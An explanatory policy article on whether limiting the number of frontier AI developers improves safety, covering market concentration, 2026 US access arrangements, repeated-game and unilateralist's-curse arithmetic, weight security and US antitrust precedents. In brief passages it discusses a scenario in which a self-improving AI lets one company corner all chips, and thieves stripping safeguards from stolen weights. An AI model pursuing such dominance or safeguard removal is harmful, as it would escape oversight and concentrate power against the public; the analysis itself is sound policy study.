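# Limiting the number of frontier AI developers for safety, and the conflict with competition policy

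## What limiting the number of frontier AI developers means

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Some people who work on AI safety think the world would be safer with only a few such developers, or with one. They argue that a small group could agree on precautions more easily and that its members would feel less pressure to cut corners to finish first. On this view, shutting out newcomers may be part of a policy's purpose. Competition policy, by contrast, presumes that the public gains when new firms can enter a market. Other critics worry about the power a closed group of developers would hold, or expect such a group to slow useful innovation.

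### The developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American companies, have a clear lead in frontier AI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. It also names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China as companies working on frontier models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, count Elon Musk's xAI as a possible fourth leader. Any such list will change, because the frontier is whatever the best current models can do, and a company that stops improving its models drops off. Anyone drafting a cap on the number of developers would have to choose the level of capability at which it applies.

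The leading developers are close together. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 tasks, from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The leader has also changed several times. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI led in August 2025, Google DeepMind took the lead that November, OpenAI regained it in December and Anthropic passed OpenAI in June 2026. *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, put all three companies within a few months of one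 another over the previous couple of years.

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter, trail them by a margin that depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in attacking and defending computer systems, as of October. The gap looked much wider when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index that month, with most of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight entry, had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old index but trailed by 12 on the new one, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, compared with the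 leader's 58.

*How far behind are open models*, a study on the forum LessWrong, shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more accurate, since a developer can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions that are already public. If a limit applied only to today's leaders, outsiders would reach the same capability in four to ten months.

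### Why the market is concentrated without any policy

Few companies develop frontier AI, even though no one has limited their number. A foundation model, meaning a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses, costs a great deal to develop but little to provide to each additional customer. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, bases its account of the market on this cost structure.

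If training a model costs F and each use costs c, one company that supplies Q uses pays F + cQ. Two companies that split the same uses pay 2F + cQ, because each must train its own model. The single company is cheaper by F however large the market grows, and its average cost, F/Q + c, falls with each additional use. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than several can.

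Vipra and Korinek (2024), in a revised version of their paper with the same title, cited estimates of $100 million to train GPT-4 and $630 million to train Google's Gemini, with the cost of the most advanced models roughly tripling each year. OpenAI charged three cents for a thousand tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4's output. These figures are now dated, but Goldstein and Salib accept in 2026 that training a frontier model is still expensive and each use of it cheap. Vipra and Korinek add that one model can serve many industries, so a company with a model for programmers can sell it to hospitals at modest extra cost, and that data and computing power are hard for a newcomer to get. In 2023 they saw a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier, but in their 2024 summary they wrote more cautiously of a tendency towards concentration. In both versions they expected intense competition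 among models behind the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, arguing that what matters is F's size relative to the whole market. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. A second training run would raise the cost of serving the same users from $6 billion to $7 billion, which the revenue would still cover. But the example makes their case look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the research and failed experiments needed to produce a model worth training. Goldstein and Salib themselves note that frontier companies run at a loss, which they attribute mainly to research, development and growth. If a company has to keep up that spending to stay at the frontier, the spending belongs in F.

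Their argument about the followers is stronger. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023; DeepSeek trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024. The smaller figure excludes the cost of DeepSeek's research, but DeepSeek has published its method, so others can repeat the result for about that sum. Following is cheap for two reasons. First, Goldstein and Salib adopt Epoch AI's estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given level about every eight months. Second, capability rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends far less ends up only a little behind. They suggest that if the cost of laying track had fallen as fast as the cost of training, the railways would have faced new competitors within a few years.

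Finally, Goldstein and Salib dispute the idea that users entrench a leading developer. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman had warned of a loop in which more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. They argue that well-built problems are the scarce input for this training, and that conversations with customers add little.

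The disagreement over the frontier itself is smaller than the essay's title suggests. Vipra and Korinek expected a few leading producers with many others behind them, and Goldstein and Salib describe much the same market. They disagree about whether competition from the others keeps the leaders' prices down and quality up. That matters a good deal to customers, but less to someone concerned with how many organisations are building the most dangerous systems. A policy to limit that number would start from three or four leaders and would mostly serve to keep companies such as Meta or Moonshot from joining them.

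### Five ways to hold the number down

The simplest way to reduce the number of developers is a merger, which turns two into one. In 2023 Google combined its own laboratory, Google Brain, with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. This left Google with one frontier team instead of two, though the number of companies stayed the same.

Governments can also control the chips and computing power needed to train frontier models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, on terms that varied by tier of country. The Trump administration abandoned the rule and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists possible replacements, from stricter worldwide licensing without tiers to narrower controls aimed at places where smugglers trade.

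Members of a safety coalition accept common rules and in return get something that outsiders do not, such as chips, safety research or access to models. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition of states that would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and use their control over the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

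Another approach is a single government-led project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project reduces the number of developers only if the state also absorbs or stops the private ones. Otherwise it adds one. The commission did not propose shutting down any private developers.

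Licensing is the remaining instrument. A developer needs the government's permission to train or release a model, and the government can refuse. The United States came close to such a system in 2026 without passing a law.

### The American access arrangements of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, whose skill at hacking alarmed officials. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directed three agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),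 a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. But ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two leading models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both until July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told customers that the government had asked for this. OpenAI held the general launch until the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress.

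Adam Conner, who wrote that account, calls the result a licensing system in practice, and repeated the judgement on the legal site Lawfare in October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Conner's employer often criticises the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order in June as an involuntary preapproval regime under another name. The legal basis is weak. A writer for Just Security argued the same month that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing unless an existing statute or a new one from Congress authorised it. The arrangement gets its force from the example of Anthropic.

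The Trump administration's AI framework is a weak way to limit the number of developers. Government approval applies to releasing a model, so any company may still train one, and there is no quota. The framework also excludes open models, as Axios noted in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. It may still favour the companies already taking part. The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it, so a newcomer has to guess the terms, which Anthropic and OpenAI know from negotiating them.

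### Entrenchment, number and pace

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage of existing firms over newcomers. It can be the intended result of a policy or an incidental side effect. Under classic public utility regulation, which Goldstein and Salib discuss and reject for AI, a government lets or even encourages one firm to dominate the market, then controls that firm's prices and quality. Entrenchment is intended here because it spares society the cost of building the same infrastructure twice. The American access arrangements are meant to improve cyber security, and any advantage they give to companies with established contacts in Washington is incidental.

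When a policy keeps newcomers out only as a side effect, officials could make entry easier by publishing the framework or helping small developers through the tests, and lose little of the security they wanted. Each of these steps weakens the policy if its safety gain comes from keeping newcomers out.

A limit on number determines who may develop frontier AI, while a limit on pace determines how fast any developer may advance, for instance by requiring a wait between generations of models. The two are separate, since two companies can still race each other and ten can all follow the same limit on pace. But each kind of limit can affect the other. A merged developer with twice the chips may move faster than either company did before. A limit on pace that binds only the leaders gives followers time to catch up, which raises the number at the frontier, though one with expensive inspections may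 keep followers away. Most of the public debate in 2026 has been about pace, including the request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a narrow antitrust exemption covering talks on safety. Critics treat such proposals as attempts to limit the number of developers.

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, or merging where this would substantially lessen competition. A merger or pact among AI developers can therefore be challenged in court, but a developer that becomes the only one because customers prefer its models has done nothing unlawful. Competition law seldom applies to acts of the state, such as a licensing statute, an export control or a national project, so an opponent usually has to show that the measure is bad policy. Competition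 policy is the wider aim of keeping markets open, and it also guides how governments write their other rules. Vipra and Korinek, for example, expect one or a few producers at the frontier but still want regulators to keep the market contestable, so that a newcomer with a better model could enter.

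## The case for few developers

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short post by the research group AI Impacts, argues openly that rival AI companies should merge or work together because dangerous AI would then be easier to slow down. A single company with a clear lead could build more powerful systems cautiously if it cared about safety, while several leading companies might each take less care in order to get ahead. AI Impacts is unsure whether the incentives make AI development a race, but companies that believe they are racing may speed up anyway, and a company with few or no competitors is less likely to believe it.

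People who quote the first half of the AI Impacts post tend to leave out the second, which says that the single company at each stage of production should be a different one. In its example, one firm makes the chips, another maintains operating systems, a third collects data, a fourth trains base models and a fifth adapts them to particular uses. Any of the five could slow the others if it became alarmed, because they would have no rival supplier, though probably none could halt progress alone. AI Impacts points out that antitrust law is usually more tolerant of mergers between a supplier and its customer than of mergers between rivals. It accepts that approach for technologies whose progress is plainly good, but not for one that might destroy humanity. The industry is not moving towards having separate companies at each stage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes vertical integration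 as a way to lower costs (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*).

### Who holds this view

*An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes an outright monopoly, at least for a time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 computing operations, and the project would hire one or more companies to build its models. Forethought calls its support tentative,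 and the note's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it, which would leave one fewer competing developer. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

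OpenAI has not withdrawn this promise, but it has stopped repeating it. Altman's principles of April 2026 omit it, and *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, since the charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June. The new principles also expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Still, the promise would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values, and while the leading developers are within months of one another, it can always claim to be just as close to AGI.

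*奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes two other episodes from OpenAI's history. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that major governments could set up a project to absorb many of the existing AI efforts. That November, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board offered his job to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and raised the possibility of merging the two companies, but Amodei declined both.

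The idea of a merger came up again in October 2026, when Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, as first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main laboratories or pass their research through one body that supplied models to participating countries. In the third, a company whose AI had learned to improve itself would use its wealth to deprive everyone else of chips. Altman called the third terrible, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), and leaned towards the inspectorate, which would not change the number of developers. The name "Demis plan" is misleading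 because, although Hassabis proposed a shared laboratory about ten years ago, 新智元 describes his recent efforts as aimed at an industry body for self-regulation.

Critics say that many more people want few developers than express that wish. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in August that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute" (Fortune, 2026). *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) says that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects to the effect of Anthropic's proposals, arguing that rules are barriers to entry if a large company can meet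 them and a ten-person start-up cannot.

Naam's description fits AI Impacts and Forethought, but it fits the companies' public positions much less well. Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 would let the Commerce Department halt training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and would require at least two independent safety assessments a year, according to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. None of those provisions caps the number of developers. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A company may want fewer rivals without saying so, and safety rules can reduce the number of rivals whether or not anyone intends it. But the people who defend a small number of developers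 as a goal are mostly researchers who would not own the resulting company.

### Agreements are easier to reach

Suppose developers want to agree on a test that every model must pass before release. If each developer has to settle terms separately with every other, n developers need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. Three developers need 3 agreements and ten need 45. Going from four developers to three halves the number, from 6 to 3.

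The number of pairs overstates the difficulty when all the developers can negotiate together or sign a text that a regulator has drafted. Even then, a large group has more members who can refuse. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, three will all accept it 73% of the time and ten only 35% of the time. Drafters can raise those odds by weakening the text until the most reluctant member will sign, so a large group's agreement may require very little.

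Cooperation among the leading companies provides some evidence for this argument. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are jointly setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent evaluators working inside each developer. They hope to open it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though 龙 reports that they still disagree about whether the authority should run its own tests or leave them to outside bodies. Ten companies, some of them Chinese, would probably not have got this far in the same time.

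But limiting the field to a few developers doesn't remove rivalry, and a single pair of rivals can be enough to block an agreement. At a summit in India in February 2026, the prime minister invited the business leaders on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, raised separate fists instead of holding each other's hands. Their companies have since quarrelled over how Anthropic counts its revenue.

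### Agreements are easier to keep

Once developers have agreed to hold back, each has a reason to cheat. Economists study this temptation with a repeated game, in which the same firms interact over many periods and can later punish a firm that cheated.

In the textbook version, n equal firms keep a joint restraint that earns them a total profit of P each period, so each gets P/n. A firm that breaks the restraint takes nearly the whole market for one period and earns about P. The others then stop cooperating, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero from then on. Let d be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's, from 0 (it ignores the future) to 1 (it values both equally). Keeping the agreement is worth

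P/n + dP/n + d²P/n + … = (P/n) / (1 − d).

Cheating is worth P. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if (P/n)/(1 − d) is at least P, which rearranges to

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a weight of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The threshold rises because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the group grows, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

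Competition authorities apply the same arithmetic to price-fixing, where the restraint is a high price and the cheat is the firm that undercuts it. Suppose three firms each give the next period a weight of 0.6. They cannot sustain a high price, because three firms need a weight of at least 0.67. If two of them merge, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the remaining two firms can keep prices high without communicating. This is one reason authorities oppose mergers in markets that already have few firms.

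In AI Impacts' account, developers would show restraint by delaying a release or running a costly safety test, and a developer would cheat by releasing early. Both sides agree that fewer firms find it easier to hold back together, but they disagree about whether the public should welcome it. Price-fixing benefits only the firms, and their customers pay for it, whereas holding back a dangerous model makes everyone else safer, although customers wait longer for a better product. The formula applies to both cases, however, so two developers patient enough to sustain a delay are also patient enough to sustain a high price. Supporters of coordinated delay therefore have to explain how to prevent price-fixing.

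The weight d also depends on how soon the others discover a cheat. Suppose each month's profit is worth 95% of the month before. If the group needs six months to notice that a member has skipped its tests, d is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 0.74, which is high enough for three developers to keep the agreement but not four. If the group can notice within three months, d rises to about 0.86, and as many as seven developers can keep the agreement. Better inspection can therefore partly substitute for a smaller group.

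A more serious problem for this model is that the threat of punishment works only if there is a later chance to punish, and AI might take away that chance. Altman's third endgame describes a developer that gets so far ahead that nobody can punish it. If a firm gives the next period a weight of 0.9 but sees a one-in-three chance that somebody wins for good before then, the effective weight falls to 0.6. At that weight, two developers could still keep their agreement but three could not, and if a permanent victory looked close enough, even two would fail. The threshold is zero at n = 1 because a sole developer has nobody to betray. This helps to explain why people who expect a sudden leap in AI tend to propose one project rather than two or three.

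The firms in the model are equal, and no outsider can take their customers. In practice, frontier developers differ in size, and the studies of open-weight models found that followers catch up within months. A developer that has signed no agreement still counts towards n if it can win the customers that the others give up by waiting.

### One dangerous release is less likely

A single careless developer can cause some harms even if all the others are careful. If a model can help someone make a pathogen and one company publishes its weights, it hardly matters that every other company held back. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of making a dangerous release over some period, independently of the others. The chance that all n developers avoid one is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one dangerous release is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

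Adding developers makes it more likely that one of them will release a harmful model, even if they all mean well and have equally good evidence. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens. In a simple example, releasing a model has a true value of −1, where any value below zero means harm. Each developer estimates this value honestly, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A lone developer would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to 40% with three developers and 82% with ten.

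These figures assume that the developers err independently. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers, train their models by similar methods and run similar tests, so they are likely to share blind spots. If they all always made the same choice, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% however many there were, and shutting out newcomers would not reduce it. If they made a single shared choice half the time and chose independently the other half, any two of them would have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of at least one dangerous release would then be (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 27%), or about 19%, with three developers, and 38% with ten.

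| Developers | Pairs | Weight on the future needed to keep a restraint | Chance of a dangerous release, independent choices | Same, with correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 27% | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 41% | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 65% | 38% |

Correlation weakens the argument for a limit without overturning it. The assumption that every developer is equally dangerous is a bigger problem. If one developer has a 20% chance of a dangerous release and four others have a 2% chance each, all independent, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 26%. Shutting down the four careful developers reduces it only to 20%, while shutting down the careless one reduces it to 8%. AI Impacts allows for this by requiring that the surviving leader be safety-conscious, but a rule that only bars newcomers keeps the early developers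 whether or not they are careful.

A merger may also reduce the number of companies without reducing the number of risky decisions. If a merged developer has three times the chips and releases three times as many models, each with its own chance of disaster, the total risk may be the same as before. On this reasoning, a merger reduces the risk only if the new company makes fewer dangerous decisions than the separate companies would have made, or makes them more carefully.

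Preventing developers from acting alone would also cure the curse, without reducing their number. In the example with honest errors, three developers who judge independently and release a model only when at least two of them favour it make the mistake about 7% of the time, less than half as often as a lone developer. This is a problem for the case for a single developer, but a smaller one for the case for a few, because every developer would have to accept a binding vote, and the earlier arguments suggest that this is easier to arrange with three than with ten.

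AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the supply chain, where the company acting alone is one that wants to slow development. If each of the five companies in its example had an independent 30% chance of objecting to a dangerous project, there would be an 83% chance that at least one objected. AI Impacts therefore wants few parties that can each advance the work alone and many that can each slow it.

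### Regulators can watch a few companies closely

Inspecting a frontier developer takes people who understand how it trains its models, and such people are scarce. A regulator with 60 of them could place 20 inside each of three developers, or 6 inside each of ten. A team of 20 could follow a model from training to release, while a team of 6 might have to rely on what the company chose to report. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders asked for an international agency able to inspect systems, require audits and track the use of computing power and energy. Such an agency could in principle cover any number of developers, but it would have far less to do with only a few.

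Closer inspection also helps developers keep an agreement, since on-site inspectors would notice skipped tests sooner than a rival would. But a regulator with only one company to watch has nothing to compare it with. If the company says a test is impossible or would take a year, inspectors cannot point to a competitor that did it in a month. They may also come to depend on the company's staff to explain the technology. A handful of developers would probably be easier to supervise than ten or one.

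### Fewer places hold weights worth stealing

A frontier model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it and can remove the model's safeguards. Because one stolen copy is enough, the overall risk depends heavily on the least secure developer. Suppose three developers hold equally dangerous models, two with a 5% chance of theft and one with a 30% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 37%. Moving all the work to one of the more secure developers would cut that to 5%.

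Forethought expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure. The project it describes could encrypt the weights and give each founding country only a part, so that a thief who broke into one country's systems would not obtain a working model.

A single project would also be a more attractive target. Governments that might have spied on three companies would concentrate on one, and a successful theft would give them the best model in the world. A large project would also have many employees and data centres, each a possible way in. The security gain from consolidation therefore depends on how much harder attackers try. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%, and consolidation would help as long as the single project's chance was lower. No one has measured these probabilities, but consolidation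 could still reduce the risk of theft despite a substantial increase in attacks if the project spends its larger budget on security.

### What supporters owe the public

If these reasons are right, some entrenchment of existing developers is intended, because each developer kept out means one fewer party to an agreement, one fewer chance of a dangerous release and one fewer set of weights to guard. Supporters are asking the public to give up the lower prices and choice that competition brings, and to trust a small group with a powerful technology, so they need to offer something in return.

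AI Impacts relies on the caution of the leading company and on suppliers who could restrain it. Forethought offers much more through an international project, whose member countries would hold shares and receive profits in proportion to their investment. Countries outside the project would also get part of the profits and access to some of its models, as long as they did not attack members or train large models without permission. The project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and the rules for its models should prevent them from being loyal to any one country or person. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres.

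The voting rules show how hard it is to make such an offer credible. Votes would be proportional to shareholdings, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company should build it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other founders would hold 15% between them, giving the founders 67% in total, just over two-thirds. Countries that joined later could therefore be outvoted on everything. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to take part, but concedes that the arrangement under-represents most of the world's population.

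A smaller measure, such as a merger or a strict licence, should also come with conditions that protect the public. The merged or licensed companies could accept limits on their prices, as public utilities do, and let outsiders check that they spend the time they gain on safety. Otherwise customers might pay more while the companies developed AI just as fast. The arrangement should also end if the danger turns out to be smaller than its supporters feared. Forethought's draft treaty sets interim terms and requires a permanent settlement within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

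## The objection from competition law

Supporters of limiting the number of developers argue that the public should accept less competition in return for more safety. Companies in other industries have made similar arguments in American courts, which have refused to weigh them. In the courts' view, Congress made competition the national policy, so companies that think competition is dangerous in their own market must take that argument to Congress.

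Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 declares "every" contract in restraint of trade illegal. Courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, because every business contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would ban them all. Some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without studying their effects or considering excuses. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this category.

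Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, deciding whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, given the facts of the industry. The challenger has to show harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The challenger can still win by showing that a milder restraint would have achieved the same benefit. Courts consider only effects on competition under this rule, so they exclude other arguments, even reasonable ones.

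### The engineers who would not bid

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its fullest answer to a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's 69,000 members included about 12,000 consulting engineers, whose profession designed bridges, airports, factories and office buildings. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation, without comparing prices, and then negotiate a fee. If they could not agree, the client could try another engineer. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to argue against it and, if that failed, withdraw.

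The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but said the rule protected the public. It argued that careful testing and calculation cost money, so engineers who had to offer the lowest price would skimp on them. Clients would get structures that were inefficient, more expensive in the end, and sometimes dangerous. The trial judge struck down the rule without deciding whether any of this was true, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle whether the judge should have considered it.

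It held that the judge had no need to. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the ban could protect quality only by keeping prices up, so the defence confirmed the harm to competition. Congress had assumed that competition improves safety and durability as well as price. Stevens accepted that there might be exceptions, but wrote that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The danger of bad engineering did not justify an exception, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm if companies make them badly. Exempting every dangerous product would amount to repealing the statute, and courts could not protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

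After the decision, a client could still prefer an expensive engineer, and an individual engineer could still decline to bid. The agreement broke the law by imposing the Society's view of competition on every client. The Society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

Frontier developers who agreed to limit competition for safety would be making the same defence as the engineers. The Court's reasoning depends on who may decide that competition is too dangerous, not on the size of the danger, so it would still apply even though a bad model might kill millions of people and a bad bridge kills dozens. A larger danger also makes it harder to justify leaving that decision to the companies. A judge who feared mass deaths might strain to find an exception, but no developer could safely plan on it.

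Only five of the eight justices who took part joined the reasoning in full. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist agreed that the ban was illegal but thought the majority went too far in what it implied about professional ethics. But a unanimous Court still relied on that reasoning in NCAA v. Alston (2021), when the governing body of American college sport asked for lenient treatment because of its social and educational aims.

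### Dentists, universities and banks

In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Federation argued that it was protecting quality of care when it forbade its members to send patients' x-rays to dental insurers. The insurers wanted the x-rays so that they could pay for the cheapest adequate treatment. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly every dental specialist around the city of Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. It argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for judging treatment, so insurers who relied on one might refuse to pay for care that a patient needed.

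A unanimous Supreme Court ruled against the dentists under the rule of reason. It saw their defense as the engineers' argument again, that customers who get the information they want will make unwise or even dangerous choices. It also noted that the Federation had not identified a single patient harmed. The Court accepted, for the sake of argument, that concern for patients might justify such a restraint in some circumstances. A developer relying on that possibility would need strong evidence, such as records of rivals dropping safety tests to meet a competitor's launch date. The opinion also quotes one of the Federation's founders telling colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money", so the developer's own files would need to be free of similar signs of a financial motive.

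A federal appeals court was more receptive in 1993. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agreed with other elite universities not to compete for students by offering larger financial-aid packages. The court sent the case back for a fuller hearing because the agreement might have let more poor students attend and so widened their choices. That reasoning helps defendants whose agreements benefit their customers as well as society. An agreement that made AI safer would partly qualify, since customers prefer models that do not harm them. However, most of the people killed in a catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it.

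The ban on anticompetitive mergers comes from another statute, the Clayton Act. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest of 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30% of the market. The banks argued that the city needed a bigger bank to attract business and develop its economy. The Supreme Court answered that a merger that harms competition is illegal even if it would be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". It said Congress had banned all anticompetitive mergers, "the benign and the malignant alike", knowing that the ban might have drawbacks.

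The banks also argued that a larger Philadelphia bank could compete with New York's banks for very large loans. Two American developers might make the same argument about competing with China. The Court answered that, by this reasoning, all of Philadelphia's banks could merge into one, because even that bank would be smaller than the largest in New York. It left open the possibility of allowing a merger needed to keep a bank solvent. A developer close to bankruptcy might fit a similar exception, but two financially healthy developers that wanted to merge so they could take more time to be careful would not.

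### Merging two frontier developers

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. As the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) explains in *Merger Law*, a merger between companies with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount.

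Suppose four frontier developers have shares of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. These shares are illustrative. The index is

30² + 30² + 25² + 15² = 900 + 900 + 625 + 225 = 2,650.

If the two smallest merge, they have 40% and the index becomes

30² + 30² + 40² = 900 + 900 + 1,600 = 3,400.

The rise is 750, or 2 × 25 × 15.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department set out their current tests in 2023. According to Locke Lord's *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The example fails both tests by a wide margin. It would also have failed the previous test, which presumed harm when the index passed 2,500 and rose by more than 200, according to Paul,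 Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*.

The Biden administration issued the 2023 guidelines, but Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made FTC chairman, kept them, according to Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*. They are not legally binding, as the Justice Department (2023) acknowledged when it released them. A judge would start from the Philadelphia decision, which presumes harm when a merger gives one company an undue share and significantly increases concentration. Hovenkamp notes that the combined share of the two largest banks in that case rose from 44% to 59%, compared with a rise from 60% to 70% for the two largest developers in the example.

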